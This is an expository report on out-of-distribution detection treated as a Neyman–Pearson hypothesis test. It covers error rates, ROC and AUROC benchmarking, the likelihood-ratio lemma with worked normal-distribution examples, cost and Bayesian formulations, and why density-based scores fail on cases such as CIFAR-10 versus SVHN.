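# Out-of-distribution detection as a Neyman–Pearson test, and what ROC curves can and cannot say about detectors

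## Detectors and their two errors

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier's good accuracy on a test set is a reason to trust it only on inputs of the same kind. It still returns an answer for other inputs, often a confident one. A detector runs beside the classifier and flags such inputs, so that the system can withhold the answer, hand the case to a person or fall back on a safer default. The detector is a hypothesis test, so the theory of tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 applies to it. Researchers mostly compare detectors by their ROC curves, which plot the rate of correct flags against the rate of false alarms.

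CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as birds, cats and trucks. A network trained on it can only give one of those ten answers, so it will mislabel a house number from SVHN, a collection of digits photographed in the street. Let p_in be the distribution that produced the training photographs and p_out be some other distribution, here the one that produces house numbers. Inputs from p_in are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from p_out are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

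The house number belongs to a class that the network never learned, which researchers call a semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, through noise, weather or a different camera. Most work on OOD detection concerns semantic shift, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter formal definition, under which a distribution counts as OOD only if nearly all of its probability lies where p_in has almost none. A perfect detector then always exists in principle, though it may be hard to build. A looser definition counts any p_out that differs from p_in. The two can then overlap, and where they do, no detector can be right about every input. This report uses the looser definition because the overlap makes the statistics interesting.

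### Score, threshold and four outcomes

A detector consists of a score s(x) and a threshold. The score is higher the more the input x looks out-of-distribution (OOD), and the detector flags every input whose score is above the threshold.

A detector can make two errors. It can flag an ID input (a false alarm) or fail to flag an OOD input (a miss). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID inputs that it flags. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it flags, so the share it misses is 1 − TPR. Statisticians call the FPR the level of the test, or its type I error rate, and the TPR its power. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between the two errors: a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Each threshold gives the detector one pair (FPR, TPR), called its operating point.

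Each rate is a share within one group, so neither depends on the groups' sizes. But those sizes matter a great deal when the detector is in use. The OOD prior π is the share of OOD inputs among all inputs the system receives.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a simple detector that uses the classifier's lack of confidence as its score. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, a threshold that catches 95% of the house numbers also flags 25.82% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and π is 0.1.

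| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD (house numbers) | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| ID (CIFAR-10 photographs) | 2,324 | 6,676 | 9,000 |
| Total | 3,274 | 6,726 | 10,000 |

Of the 3,274 flags, 950 are correct, or 29%. In general, the share of flags that are correct is π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR). If π falls to 0.01 and the operating point stays the same, 95 of 2,651 flags are correct, or less than 4%.

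The table also shows why accuracy is a poor measure. This detector classifies 7,626 of the 10,000 inputs correctly, while a useless detector that never flags anything classifies 9,000 correctly.

### Outliers, OOD inputs and mistakes

People use the word "detection" for three different tasks: finding outliers, which are inputs that are improbable under p_in; finding OOD inputs, which came from a different distribution; and finding inputs that the classifier will get wrong. These tasks are easy to confuse partly because an input such as a house number shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier plausibly fits all three descriptions, though other inputs fit only one.

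Suppose the CIFAR-10 test set contains a pink truck photographed from directly above, and the network correctly classifies it as a truck. The picture is an outlier because p_in rarely produces anything like it, but it is still ID. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this distinction explicit in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, noting that an outlier may come from a low-density region of the training distribution without any distribution shift.

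Covariate shift can produce an input that is only OOD. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test photographs step by step. At a brightness factor of 2, their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so it still classified most of the photographs correctly, including one of a cat. A mildly brightened photograph of a cat could pass for an ordinary one taken in strong sun, which p_in often produces, but it came from a different process. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example that requires no judgement about pictures. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A value of 0 drawn from the second distribution is OOD even though the first distribution's density peaks there, and no one could tell from the value alone which distribution it came from.

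Mistakes on ordinary ID inputs are the most common of the three cases. Guérin and colleagues show an unaltered CIFAR-10 test photograph of a frog that their network misclassified. Ambiguity also causes mistakes on ID inputs. Many photographs in ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, contain things from several classes, and a classifier may name one of them but not the one on the label.

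A simulation by Guérin and colleagues shows how much the difference matters for safety. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true ID and OOD labels, then counted how many of the classifier's errors it would stop across two network designs and 27 OOD datasets. When the OOD inputs belonged to new classes, the median share of errors stopped was below 93%. The remaining errors were on ID inputs, which a perfect OOD detector lets through by design.

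That figure depends on the mix of inputs, and in practice the mix can be far less favorable. If the classifier has the 95.06% accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 network, then on the earlier 10,000 inputs with π = 0.1 it makes about 445 mistakes on the ID photographs and 1,000 on the house numbers. The perfect OOD detector stops 1,000 of these 1,445 errors, or about 69%. This share falls as OOD inputs become rarer, to about 17% at π = 0.01.

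Paplhám and colleagues derive the same separation theoretically. The best possible score for OOD detection is the likelihood ratio, a ratio of input densities that does not depend on the classifier's loss. In a regression example where they knew every distribution exactly, the best OOD score rejected the region with little training data, while the score that minimised the predictor's average loss rejected the region with noisy answers.

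### The maximum-softmax baseline

The modern literature on detection with deep networks largely starts from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the two tasks in the title, which are two of the three tasks, as separate problems with one solution. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one. They used the largest of these, the probability of the predicted class, to measure how normal the input is, and its negative serves as an OOD score. The method needs no retraining and no examples of OOD inputs. The table above uses this detector.

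Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the probability is misleading when taken at face value. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. But it was even more confident on the digits, and a detector needs only that gap. They measured the difference with the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores above a random ID input, which is 50% for guessing. The AUROC was 95% for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, 85% for the digits against typeface letters, and only 61% for newspapers against weblogs, using a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text.

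Hendrycks and Gimpel's choice of AUROC has shaped the field as much as their baseline has. Accuracy was unsuitable, for the reason the never-flagging detector illustrates. Reporting an operating point would have required a threshold, and a researcher with no particular application in mind cannot know how to weigh misses against false alarms to choose the right one. The AUROC, they wrote, "sidesteps the issue of threshold selection", which made it a sensible choice for a paper proposing a task for others to take up. They also warned that AUROC is not ideal when one class is far more common than the other, so they reported the area under the precision–recall curve as well.

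The baseline is still used for comparison, though its score measures how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that fit several labels with a set of OOD images, and found that scores of this kind separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier was unsure about the ImageNet photographs because more than one label was reasonable. It can also be confident about OOD images, and on pictures of striped textures the same scores did about as well as chance.

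### How benchmarks test a detector

Nobody has a sample of everything outside the training distribution, so benchmarks use other datasets as stand-ins. OpenOOD v1.5 is the common reference, and both Park and colleagues and Paplhám and colleagues still used its datasets in 2026. In its CIFAR-10 test, a network is trained on the 50,000 training photographs, and 9,000 unseen test photographs are the ID inputs. Six other datasets provide the OOD inputs. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show other kinds of object, form the "near" group. The other four, which show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, form the "far" group. Zhang and colleagues removed pictures of things that CIFAR-10 also covers, such as cats, because these would not be OOD. They removed 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet.

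The detector then scores every input, and the benchmark reports its AUROC on each OOD dataset or an average over a group. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods this way and found no overall winner. For example, ASH, which prunes and simplifies the network's internal activations, reached 95.7% on the far group for ImageNet, ten points above the softmax baseline, but only 78.5% on the far group for CIFAR-10, twelve points below the baseline.

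Benchmarks usually also report the FPR at 95% TPR. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, uses it because a deployed detector works at a single threshold. The figure is the share of ID inputs above the highest threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. A detector that guesses at random has an FPR of about 95%, because it flags the same share of both groups.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that this procedure sets a new threshold for each OOD dataset, using inputs that are supposed to be unknown. A real system has a single threshold. They tested a single threshold with ODIN, a refinement of the softmax baseline (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*). At a threshold that flagged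 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs, ODIN caught 95.7% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures and 49.1% of the house numbers, so a detector with one threshold has one FPR but a separate TPR for each kind of OOD input.

### Which class counts as positive

The meaning of "true positive" and "false positive" depends on which class is called positive, and researchers have never agreed on this. Zhang and colleagues count OOD as positive, in line with the usual practice for rare or abnormal cases, as does *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Liang and colleagues count ID as positive, and so do *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Papers cite others that use the opposite convention and switch definitions without saying so, as *Robust Uncertainty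 Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes critically.

Switching which class counts as positive leaves the AUROC unchanged, provided that one also reverses the sign of the score, but it changes what the FPR at 95% TPR measures. Suppose that two papers each report an FPR of 30%, the first with OOD as positive and the second with ID as positive. The first detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and 30% of ID inputs. The second accepts 95% of ID inputs and 30% of OOD inputs, so it flags 5% of ID inputs and 70% of OOD inputs. With OOD as positive for both, their operating points (FPR, TPR) are (0.30, 0.95) and (0.05, 0.70), and one cannot convert one reported figure into the other without the rest of the curve.

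From here on, OOD is always the positive class, and results from papers that use the opposite convention are converted to match. For example, Li and colleagues treat ID as positive and report that detectors based on a classifier's outputs had an average FPR above 60% at 95% TPR on ImageNet. With OOD as positive, those detectors had an average TPR below 40% at 5% FPR.

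## The Neyman–Pearson problem and its solution

An OOD detector chooses between two hypotheses about where an input x came from. The null hypothesis, H0, is that x came from p_in, and the alternative, H1, is that x came from p_out. Flagging x means rejecting H0. Zhang and Wischik (2022) set the task out this way in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* and trace the idea to a 1994 paper by C. M. Bishop on novelty detection. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests each pixel of an image separately, where x is the list of numbers that a network computes for that pixel.

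Statisticians call a hypothesis simple if it specifies the distribution completely. Here we assume both hypotheses are simple and the detector's designer knows p_in and p_out exactly. Nobody knows p_out for real outliers, so the next section drops this assumption. But with it, the problem has an exact solution, which most later methods approximate.

Neyman and Pearson published the solution in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They doubted that probability theory alone could show whether any particular hypothesis was true, so they looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not lead to errors too often in the long run. Similarly, a detector can have a low error rate over many photographs without proving that any one of them is OOD.

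They also saw why a test needs an alternative hypothesis. They drew a cloud of points for H0 and marked four regions of different shapes, each containing the same share of the cloud. Rejecting H0 in any one of these regions gives the same FPR, so H0 alone is no basis for choosing among them. The best region is the one that contains the largest share of the alternative's cloud.

### Why the limit goes on false alarms

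Neyman and Pearson compared the choice between the two errors to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require to convict. Whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends on the punishment and the danger to the public, and they left it to the investigator to decide how to balance the two errors.

Their method nevertheless treats the two errors unequally. The user sets a limit α on the FPR, and the test maximizes the TPR within that limit. Limiting the FPR is practical for OOD detection because it depends only on p_in and the flagging rule, and developers usually have thousands of ID examples with which to estimate it. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), for instance, defines the FPR as the probability of flagging an ID input and derives an upper bound on it from calibration data. The TPR depends on p_out, for which there may be no representative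 sample.

This argument is about what one can measure. It does not imply that false alarms are the worse error, and in many uses a miss does more harm. One can also reverse the roles by fixing the TPR and minimising the FPR, as benchmarks do when they report the FPR at 95% TPR. If ID is the positive class, however, the benchmark figure has the original Neyman–Pearson form. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) states explicitly that the figure is then one minus the power of a test at level 0.05.

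### The problem and the lemma

Let C(x), a number between 0 and 1, be the probability that the detector flags x. For an ordinary detector with a threshold, C(x) is 1 above the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The FPR is the average of C(x) over ID inputs, E_in[C(x)], and the TPR is its average over OOD inputs, E_out[C(x)]. In this notation, which Paplhám and colleagues also use, the Neyman–Pearson problem is:

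maximise E_out[C(x)] subject to E_in[C(x)] ≤ α.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the solution. Compute the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) and compare it with a constant k:

- if the ratio is above k, flag x;
- if the ratio is below k, pass x;
- if the ratio equals k, flag x with some probability γ.

The designer picks k and γ so that the FPR is exactly α.

This works because the likelihood ratio at x is the TPR gained per unit of FPR added when we flag a small region around x. Flagging that region raises the FPR in proportion to p_in(x) and the TPR in proportion to p_out(x). We therefore get the highest TPR by flagging the regions with the highest ratio first and stopping when the FPR reaches its limit, α.

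The proof takes only a few lines. Let C* be the ratio test and let C be any other detector whose FPR is at most α. Consider the product

(C*(x) − C(x)) · (p_out(x) − k·p_in(x)).

This product is never negative. Where the ratio is above k, the second factor is positive, and C*(x) = 1, so the first factor cannot be negative. Where the ratio is below k, the second factor is negative, and C*(x) = 0, so the first factor cannot be positive. Where the ratio equals k, the second factor is zero. Adding up the product over all x (integrating, if x is continuous) gives

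(TPR* − TPR) − k·(FPR* − FPR) ≥ 0,

where the starred rates belong to C*. Since FPR* = α and FPR ≤ α, the term k·(FPR* − FPR) is at least zero. So TPR* − TPR is at least zero too, and no detector within the limit catches more OOD inputs than C*.

*A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* (Efendi, Dulek and colleagues, 2026) also states the lemma's two other parts. First, a test of this form exists for every α between 0 and 1. Second, any detector that does equally well must make the same decisions as the ratio test, except where the ratio equals k or on a set of inputs that has zero probability under both distributions. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2013), the best test need not have an FPR as high as α if some test detects every OOD input with an FPR below α. This can happen when OOD inputs fall where p_in has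 almost no probability, as in the stricter definition of OOD from *OpenOOD v1.5*.

The level α affects only k and γ, so the likelihood ratio is the best score for every α. Any strictly increasing function of the ratio, such as its logarithm, orders the inputs the same way and gives the same tests.

### Ties

Without the probability γ, the lemma fails for some values of α. Suppose a detector uses only one yes-or-no feature, which is present in 20% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs. These numbers come from a worked example in the lecture notes *Most powerful tests for two simple hypotheses*. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.2 = 2 when the feature is present and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 when it is absent.

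Let α be 0.05. Flagging every input that has the feature gives an FPR of 0.2, which exceeds α. Without randomisation, the only detector within the limit is one that flags nothing, which has a TPR of zero. The lemma's solution is to randomly flag a quarter of the inputs that have the feature. The FPR is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and the TPR is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10.

Bell (2004), in *The Neyman-Pearson Lemma*, gives the general formula γ = [P(ratio ≤ k) − (1 − α)] / P(ratio = k), where both probabilities are under the ID distribution. In the example this is (1 − 0.95)/0.2 = 0.25. Efendi and colleagues point out that the randomised test can also be viewed as a mixture of two ordinary ones. With probability γ the detector flags ratios of k or more, and otherwise it flags only ratios above k.

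Few engineers would want a safety system to treat two identical inputs differently at random, and usually it does not have to. If the ratio varies continuously, it equals k with probability zero and γ does not matter. Ties with k can occur when the data are counts, as in Bell's example of a laser radar that counts photons, or when a detector rounds its scores coarsely.

### A worked example

Take the pair of distributions from the previous section: p_in is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and p_out is N(2,1). The constants in the two densities cancel, so the likelihood ratio is

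exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(2x − 2).

The ratio rises with x, so the best test flags every x above some threshold. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 1.645, because 5% of N(0,1) lies above that value. The corresponding k is exp(2 × 1.645 − 2), or about 3.63. The TPR is the share of N(2,1) above 1.645, which is about 0.64.

The remaining 36% of OOD inputs are not a sign of a badly designed detector. By the lemma, nothing that sees only x can catch more of them at this FPR. Bell gives the TPR for any mean μ above zero and any common standard deviation σ as

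TPR = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of N(0,1) below z and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Only the distance between the means in standard deviations matters. With μ/σ = 2, tightening α to 0.01 reduces the TPR to 0.37, and relaxing it to 0.10 raises the TPR to 0.76.

Other tests with the same FPR do worse. One detector flags the 5% of values least probable under p_in, those below −1.96 or above 1.96. It catches about 52% of OOD inputs, because half of its 5% FPR comes from the lower tail, where p_out has almost no probability. A detector that flags the values closest to 0 can also have an FPR of 5%, but it catches less than 1% of OOD inputs.

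In a less obvious comparison, Neyman and Pearson use five observations from a normal distribution with a known mean to test whether its standard deviation is larger than a stated value. The best test measures the spread around the known mean. The ordinary sample variance, which measures the spread around the sample's own average, would be a natural choice too, and they suspected that people had often used it. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated one and α is 0.01, the best test misses the difference 42% of the time and the sample variance misses it 49% of the time. Both tests have a false alarm rate of α, so the loss would not show up in data from H0.

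In the normal example, the threshold of 1.645 would be the same for any OOD mean above zero, not just 2. For a mean below zero, the best test would flag low values instead, which is a problem when p_out is unknown.

### Putting a price on each error

Instead of limiting one error, a user can put a price on both. Paplhám and colleagues write this cost form as

minimise c1·FPR + c2·(1 − TPR),

where c1 is the price of false alarms and c2 the price of misses. To solve it, rewrite the total as c2 plus the sum over all x of C(x)·(c1·p_in(x) − c2·p_out(x)). Each input contributes separately, so the detector should flag x whenever the bracket is negative. That happens when p_out(x)/p_in(x) is above c1/c2. The solution is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio, and the threshold is now simply c1/c2.

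A ratio test with a limit on its FPR therefore also minimizes a weighted sum of the two error rates, with weights c1 and c2 such that c1/c2 = k. *Most powerful tests for two simple hypotheses* uses this fact to prove the lemma. Since no test has a lower weighted sum, any rival with no more false alarms must have at least as many misses.

Choosing α therefore implies a relative weight for false alarms and misses, even if nobody states it. In the normal example, α = 0.05 corresponds to c1/c2 = 3.63. At that threshold, reducing the FPR by 0.1 percentage points lowers the TPR by about 0.36 percentage points. At α = 0.01 the ratio is 14.2, so a team that picks 0.01 because it sounds strict has in effect weighted the FPR about fourteen times as heavily as the miss rate. With equal weights, the threshold on the likelihood ratio is 1, and the detector flags x above 1, which gives an FPR of 0.16 and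 a TPR of 0.84.

The two forms differ at ties. When the ratio equals c1/c2, flagging and passing have the same expected loss, so any choice is optimal and the expected-loss form never needs randomisation. Randomising at ties is useful only when the FPR has a fixed limit.

### Adding the OOD prior

The prices c1 and c2 apply to rates, but people pay for individual errors, whose numbers also depend on the OOD prior π. Let a be the cost of one false alarm and b the cost of one miss. The average cost per input is

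(1 − π)·a·FPR + π·b·(1 − TPR).

This is the cost form with c1 = (1 − π)·a and c2 = π·b, so the best detector flags x when the likelihood ratio is above (1 − π)·a/(π·b). MIT's *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses* (2015) derives the same threshold by comparing the expected cost of each decision for a single input.

The Bayesian form of the problem works directly with the posterior, the probability that x is OOD given its value. Writing LR for the likelihood ratio, Zhang and Wischik use Bayes' theorem to obtain

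P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − π)/(π·LR)).

The posterior rises with the ratio, so thresholding the posterior is equivalent to thresholding the ratio. Flagging x has an expected loss of a·(1 − P(OOD | x)), and passing it has an expected loss of b·P(OOD | x). Flagging therefore has the lower expected loss when the posterior is above a/(a + b), which is one half if a = b. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) gives the corresponding rule for two classes of unequal size.

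In the normal example with π = 0.1, an input exactly at the threshold of 1.645 has a posterior probability of 0.29 of being OOD. The test at α = 0.05 therefore flags some inputs that are more likely to be ID than OOD, which is reasonable if a miss is sufficiently worse than a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold on the likelihood ratio rises to 9, and the detector catches fewer than half of the OOD inputs. At π = 0.01, the threshold rises to 99, and the detector catches about a tenth of them.

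The table shows how far the operating point moves when only the user's information changes. The detector scores inputs by the same likelihood ratio in every row.

| Form | What the user specifies | Threshold on the ratio | Flags x above | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | α = 0.05 | 3.63 | 1.645 | 0.050 | 0.64 |
| Cost | c1 = c2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.159 | 0.84 |
| Bayesian | π = 0.1, a = b | 9 | 2.10 | 0.018 | 0.46 |
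| Bayesian | π = 0.1, b = 10a | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.172 | 0.85 |

### What the user has to know

The Bayesian form needs the most information because it requires the costs of both errors and the OOD prior π. For a detector, the prior may be the hardest to supply, since it depends on how often the detector will receive inputs that its developers did not anticipate. The cost form does not need a separate estimate of π because c1 and c2 already include it, so someone who knows the cost of each individual error still needs π to calculate c1 and c2.

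Costs can be just as hard to state. Feng and colleagues write that assigning them is sometimes "difficult or immoral", as in the diagnosis of severe disease. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) makes the same point about medical screening, where anxiety and pain are hard to quantify exactly. The constrained form needs neither costs nor a prior. A hospital may know how many false alarms its staff can review in a day even if it does not know what cost to assign to a missed case.

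For users who know the costs but not the prior, the MIT notes mention the compromise of choosing the threshold that minimises the larger of two expected costs, a·FPR for ID inputs and b·(1 − TPR) for OOD inputs. With equal costs in the normal example, this threshold is x = 1.

The forms also differ in how accurate the score has to be. In the constrained form, the score only has to order the inputs correctly, because the designer can set the threshold from ID scores. A score equal to ten times the true ratio would work just as well. In the cost and Bayesian forms, the threshold is a specific number, so the score must have the right scale. If a detector uses the inflated score with the threshold of 9 from the third row of the table, it will flag inputs whose true ratio is above 0.9, and its FPR will be 17% instead of 1.8%.

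Because detection needs only the order of the inputs, it doesn't require a pure sample of OOD inputs, as Kliger and Fleishman (2018) describe in *Novelty Detection with GAN*. Suppose a developer has unlabelled inputs, of which an unknown share π is OOD. The density of this mixture divided by p_in is π·LR + (1 − π), which rises with LR. The developer can therefore get the best ordering by comparing the mixture with ID data, without knowing π. Computing the posterior would still require an estimate of π.

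In the constrained form, the user still judges the consequences of errors when choosing α, though using a conventional value such as 0.05 can conceal that judgement.

### What "optimal" means here

The lemma guarantees that a test is optimal only for a particular p_in and p_out. For example, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses a Neyman–Pearson argument to justify the Mahalanobis distance, a popular score that measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how features vary within a class. The derivation assumes that each class's features follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and that OOD features are spread evenly over the region of interest. Because p_out is then constant, the likelihood ratio depends only on p_in, and the best test flags inputs with low density under p_in. The distance to the nearest class only approximately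 ranks inputs by this density, because p_in is a sum over all the classes. If real OOD features cluster somewhere, the optimality claim no longer applies.

The guarantee also covers only two error rates, and neither depends on the classifier that the detector is meant to protect. Suppose that in the normal example, x is a noisy measurement of some quantity, and a classifier has to decide whether that quantity is positive or negative. On ID inputs, it will make most of its mistakes near x = 0. The likelihood ratio there is about exp(−2), or 0.14, so the test at α = 0.05 passes all of these inputs, however accurate the classifier is.

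Paplhám and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement in their one-dimensional regression example. They compared the likelihood ratio and the expected loss, each the optimal score for its own objective, and let each reject the 20% of inputs in use that it scored highest. Of the inputs rejected by at least one score, at most 1% were rejected by both.

Neyman and Pearson's theory counts all false alarms alike. If an error is unavoidable, they wrote, "it does not matter on which sample we make it". They qualified this in a footnote, writing that if someone will use the accepted samples for a purpose and discard the rest, other ideas of value may enter and the problem is no longer simply one of telling two hypotheses apart. This applies to a detector that decides which inputs a classifier answers, and a later section works out how the best rule changes.

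## When the outliers are unknown

The Neyman–Pearson lemma requires p_out, which is unknown for real outliers. Many papers therefore leave it out of the alternative hypothesis. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) takes H0 to be that x came from p_in and H1 to be that it did not. *TSRE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same hypotheses. In both papers, ID data alone determine which inputs the detector rejects.

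This alternative is composite, meaning that it contains more than one distribution, in this case every distribution except p_in. The lemma gives a best test against each of them separately. A single test that is best against all of them is called uniformly most powerful, and in general none exists.

### Different outliers need different tests

In the earlier example with p_in = N(0,1) and α = 0.05, the best test against N(2,1) flags x above 1.645, and the best test against N(−2,1) flags x below −1.645. Each is the only best test for its own p_out, and they flag no inputs in common, so no test is best against both. If the outliers come from N(−2,1), flagging x above 1.645 catches only about 0.01% of them. Flagging everything beyond ±1.96 catches about half of the outliers from either distribution, which is a sensible compromise but not the best test against either.

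If the alternative includes every possible p_out, compromise fails too. For any detector, some p_out is concentrated on the inputs it is least likely to flag. The TPR against that p_out is the smallest value of C(x), the probability of flagging x. The FPR is an average of C(x), so the smallest value cannot exceed it. The worst-case TPR is therefore at most α, which a detector can reach by ignoring x and flagging 5% of inputs at random. Any detector that does better than this against some outliers must do worse against others.

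Outliers that closely resemble ID data are hard for every test. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) proves a version of this for batches of m inputs that all come from one distribution. It measures how far p_out is from p_in by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If √m times this distance grows without limit, the power of the paper's test tends to 1. If that product shrinks to zero, the power is at most α in the limit, no better than random flagging. Larger batches can therefore make smaller shifts detectable, but a detector that judges one input at a time lacks this advantage.

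The exception is a family of outliers whose likelihood ratios all order the inputs in the same way. For example, the ratio of N(μ,1) to N(0,1) is exp(μx − μ²/2), which rises with x whenever μ is above zero, so the same threshold of 1.645 served for every positive mean. Such a family has a monotone likelihood ratio, meaning that there is a single statistic T(x) for which the ratio never falls as T(x) rises, whichever p_out in the family is chosen. By the Karlin–Rubin theorem, flagging large values of T(x) is then uniformly most powerful.

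Spread gives another example. The ratio of the N(0,σ²) density to the N(0,1) density is (1/σ)·exp((1 − 1/σ²)·x²/2). If σ is above 1, this ratio rises as x moves away from zero, so flagging values beyond ±1.96 is the best test against every wider normal distribution with mean zero. If σ is below 1, the ratio falls as x moves away from zero, and the best test flags the values closest to zero. To use the exception, a designer has to know in which direction the outliers differ from p_in. An engineer may know that a fault can only raise a sensor's reading, but it is hard to imagine one statistic that orders every kind of unfamiliar photograph.

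Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, call the likelihood-ratio test uniformly most powerful for OOD detection, but their theorem fixes a single outlier distribution p_out, so it proves only that the test is most powerful against that distribution.

### Low density as a score

A popular approach is to fit a model of p_in and flag inputs with low density. This is the ratio test against a constant p_out, so it relies on the same implicit assumption about outliers as the Mahalanobis distance in the previous section.

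Bishop proposed the constant in 1994, and Zhang and Wischik explain that it expresses the idea that outliers could be spread over a large area. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) points out that most work on novelty detection implicitly makes the same assumption, and warns that such methods can perform arbitrarily badly if the outliers are far from uniform and overlap substantially with p_in.

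Whether p_out is constant also depends on how we represent the data. Suppose we replace each x from N(0,1) with u = Φ(x), the share of the distribution that lies below x. ID values of u are then uniform between 0 and 1, so they all have density 1 and a density score cannot rank them. The likelihood ratio does not change, because the substitution multiplies p_in and p_out by the same factor. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, credit Le Lan and Dinh (2020) with showing that this problem affects even a perfect model of p_in.

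The density score can fail badly when p_out is narrow. Let p_in be N(0,1) and p_out be N(0, 0.1²), an example that Lin and Gu also use. The likelihood ratio p_out/p_in is 10·exp(−49.5x²), which equals 10 at x = 0 and is practically zero at x = 1. Values near zero are therefore the most suspicious, but the density score ranks them as the least suspicious because they have the highest density under p_in.

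| Score | Flags at FPR 0.05 | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low density under p_in | x beyond ±1.96 | practically 0 | 0.06 |
| Likelihood ratio | x within ±0.063 | 0.47 | 0.94 |

An outlier would have to lie 19.6 of its own standard deviations from zero to reach the upper threshold. The density score ranks a random outlier above a random ID value only if the outlier is farther from zero, which happens 6% of the time. The likelihood ratio ranks the inputs in the opposite order, so its AUROC is 0.94. The density model is perfect here, so the error comes entirely from the assumption about p_out.

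Zhang and Wischik note that in high dimensions, density can be high where there are no training data, contrary to what people often expect. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If each were an independent draw from N(0,1), almost every sample would lie in a thin shell about 55 from the origin. The density would be highest at the origin, where there would be practically no samples. Outliers with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate would lie about 5.5 from the origin, far from all training data, and a density score would rank them as more normal than the training data.

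### CIFAR-10 and the house numbers

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues found something similar with real images. They trained deep generative models, which learn a probability density for images, on CIFAR-10. The models gave house numbers from SVHN a higher density than CIFAR-10's own test photographs. Models trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave a higher density to handwritten digits, and in both pairs the simpler images got the higher density. Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation was that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance, as in the narrow normal example.

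Several other explanations followed. Nalisnick and colleagues suggested in a second paper that a detector should ask whether an input's density is typical of ID data, rather than whether it is high. Kirichenko and colleagues blamed the design of the networks, which learn generic image features. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explained the result with an identity for the average log density that a model P gives to data from a distribution Q:

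average log density = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly P fits Q and is zero if they are equal. H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how spread out Q is. In the normal example, the poor fit lowers the outliers' average log density by 1.81, but their lower entropy raises it by 2.30 relative to ID data. The average is therefore −0.92 for the outliers and −1.42 for ID data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that CIFAR-10 photographs likewise have far more entropy than house numbers. They measured neither entropy, because entropy is hard to estimate for images.

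Lily Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the models fit badly. If no image could be both a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, so a high density would be an error. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem discuss this view and accept that poor fit may be part of the cause. The two explanations differ on whether a better model would solve the problem, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's paper does not settle this.

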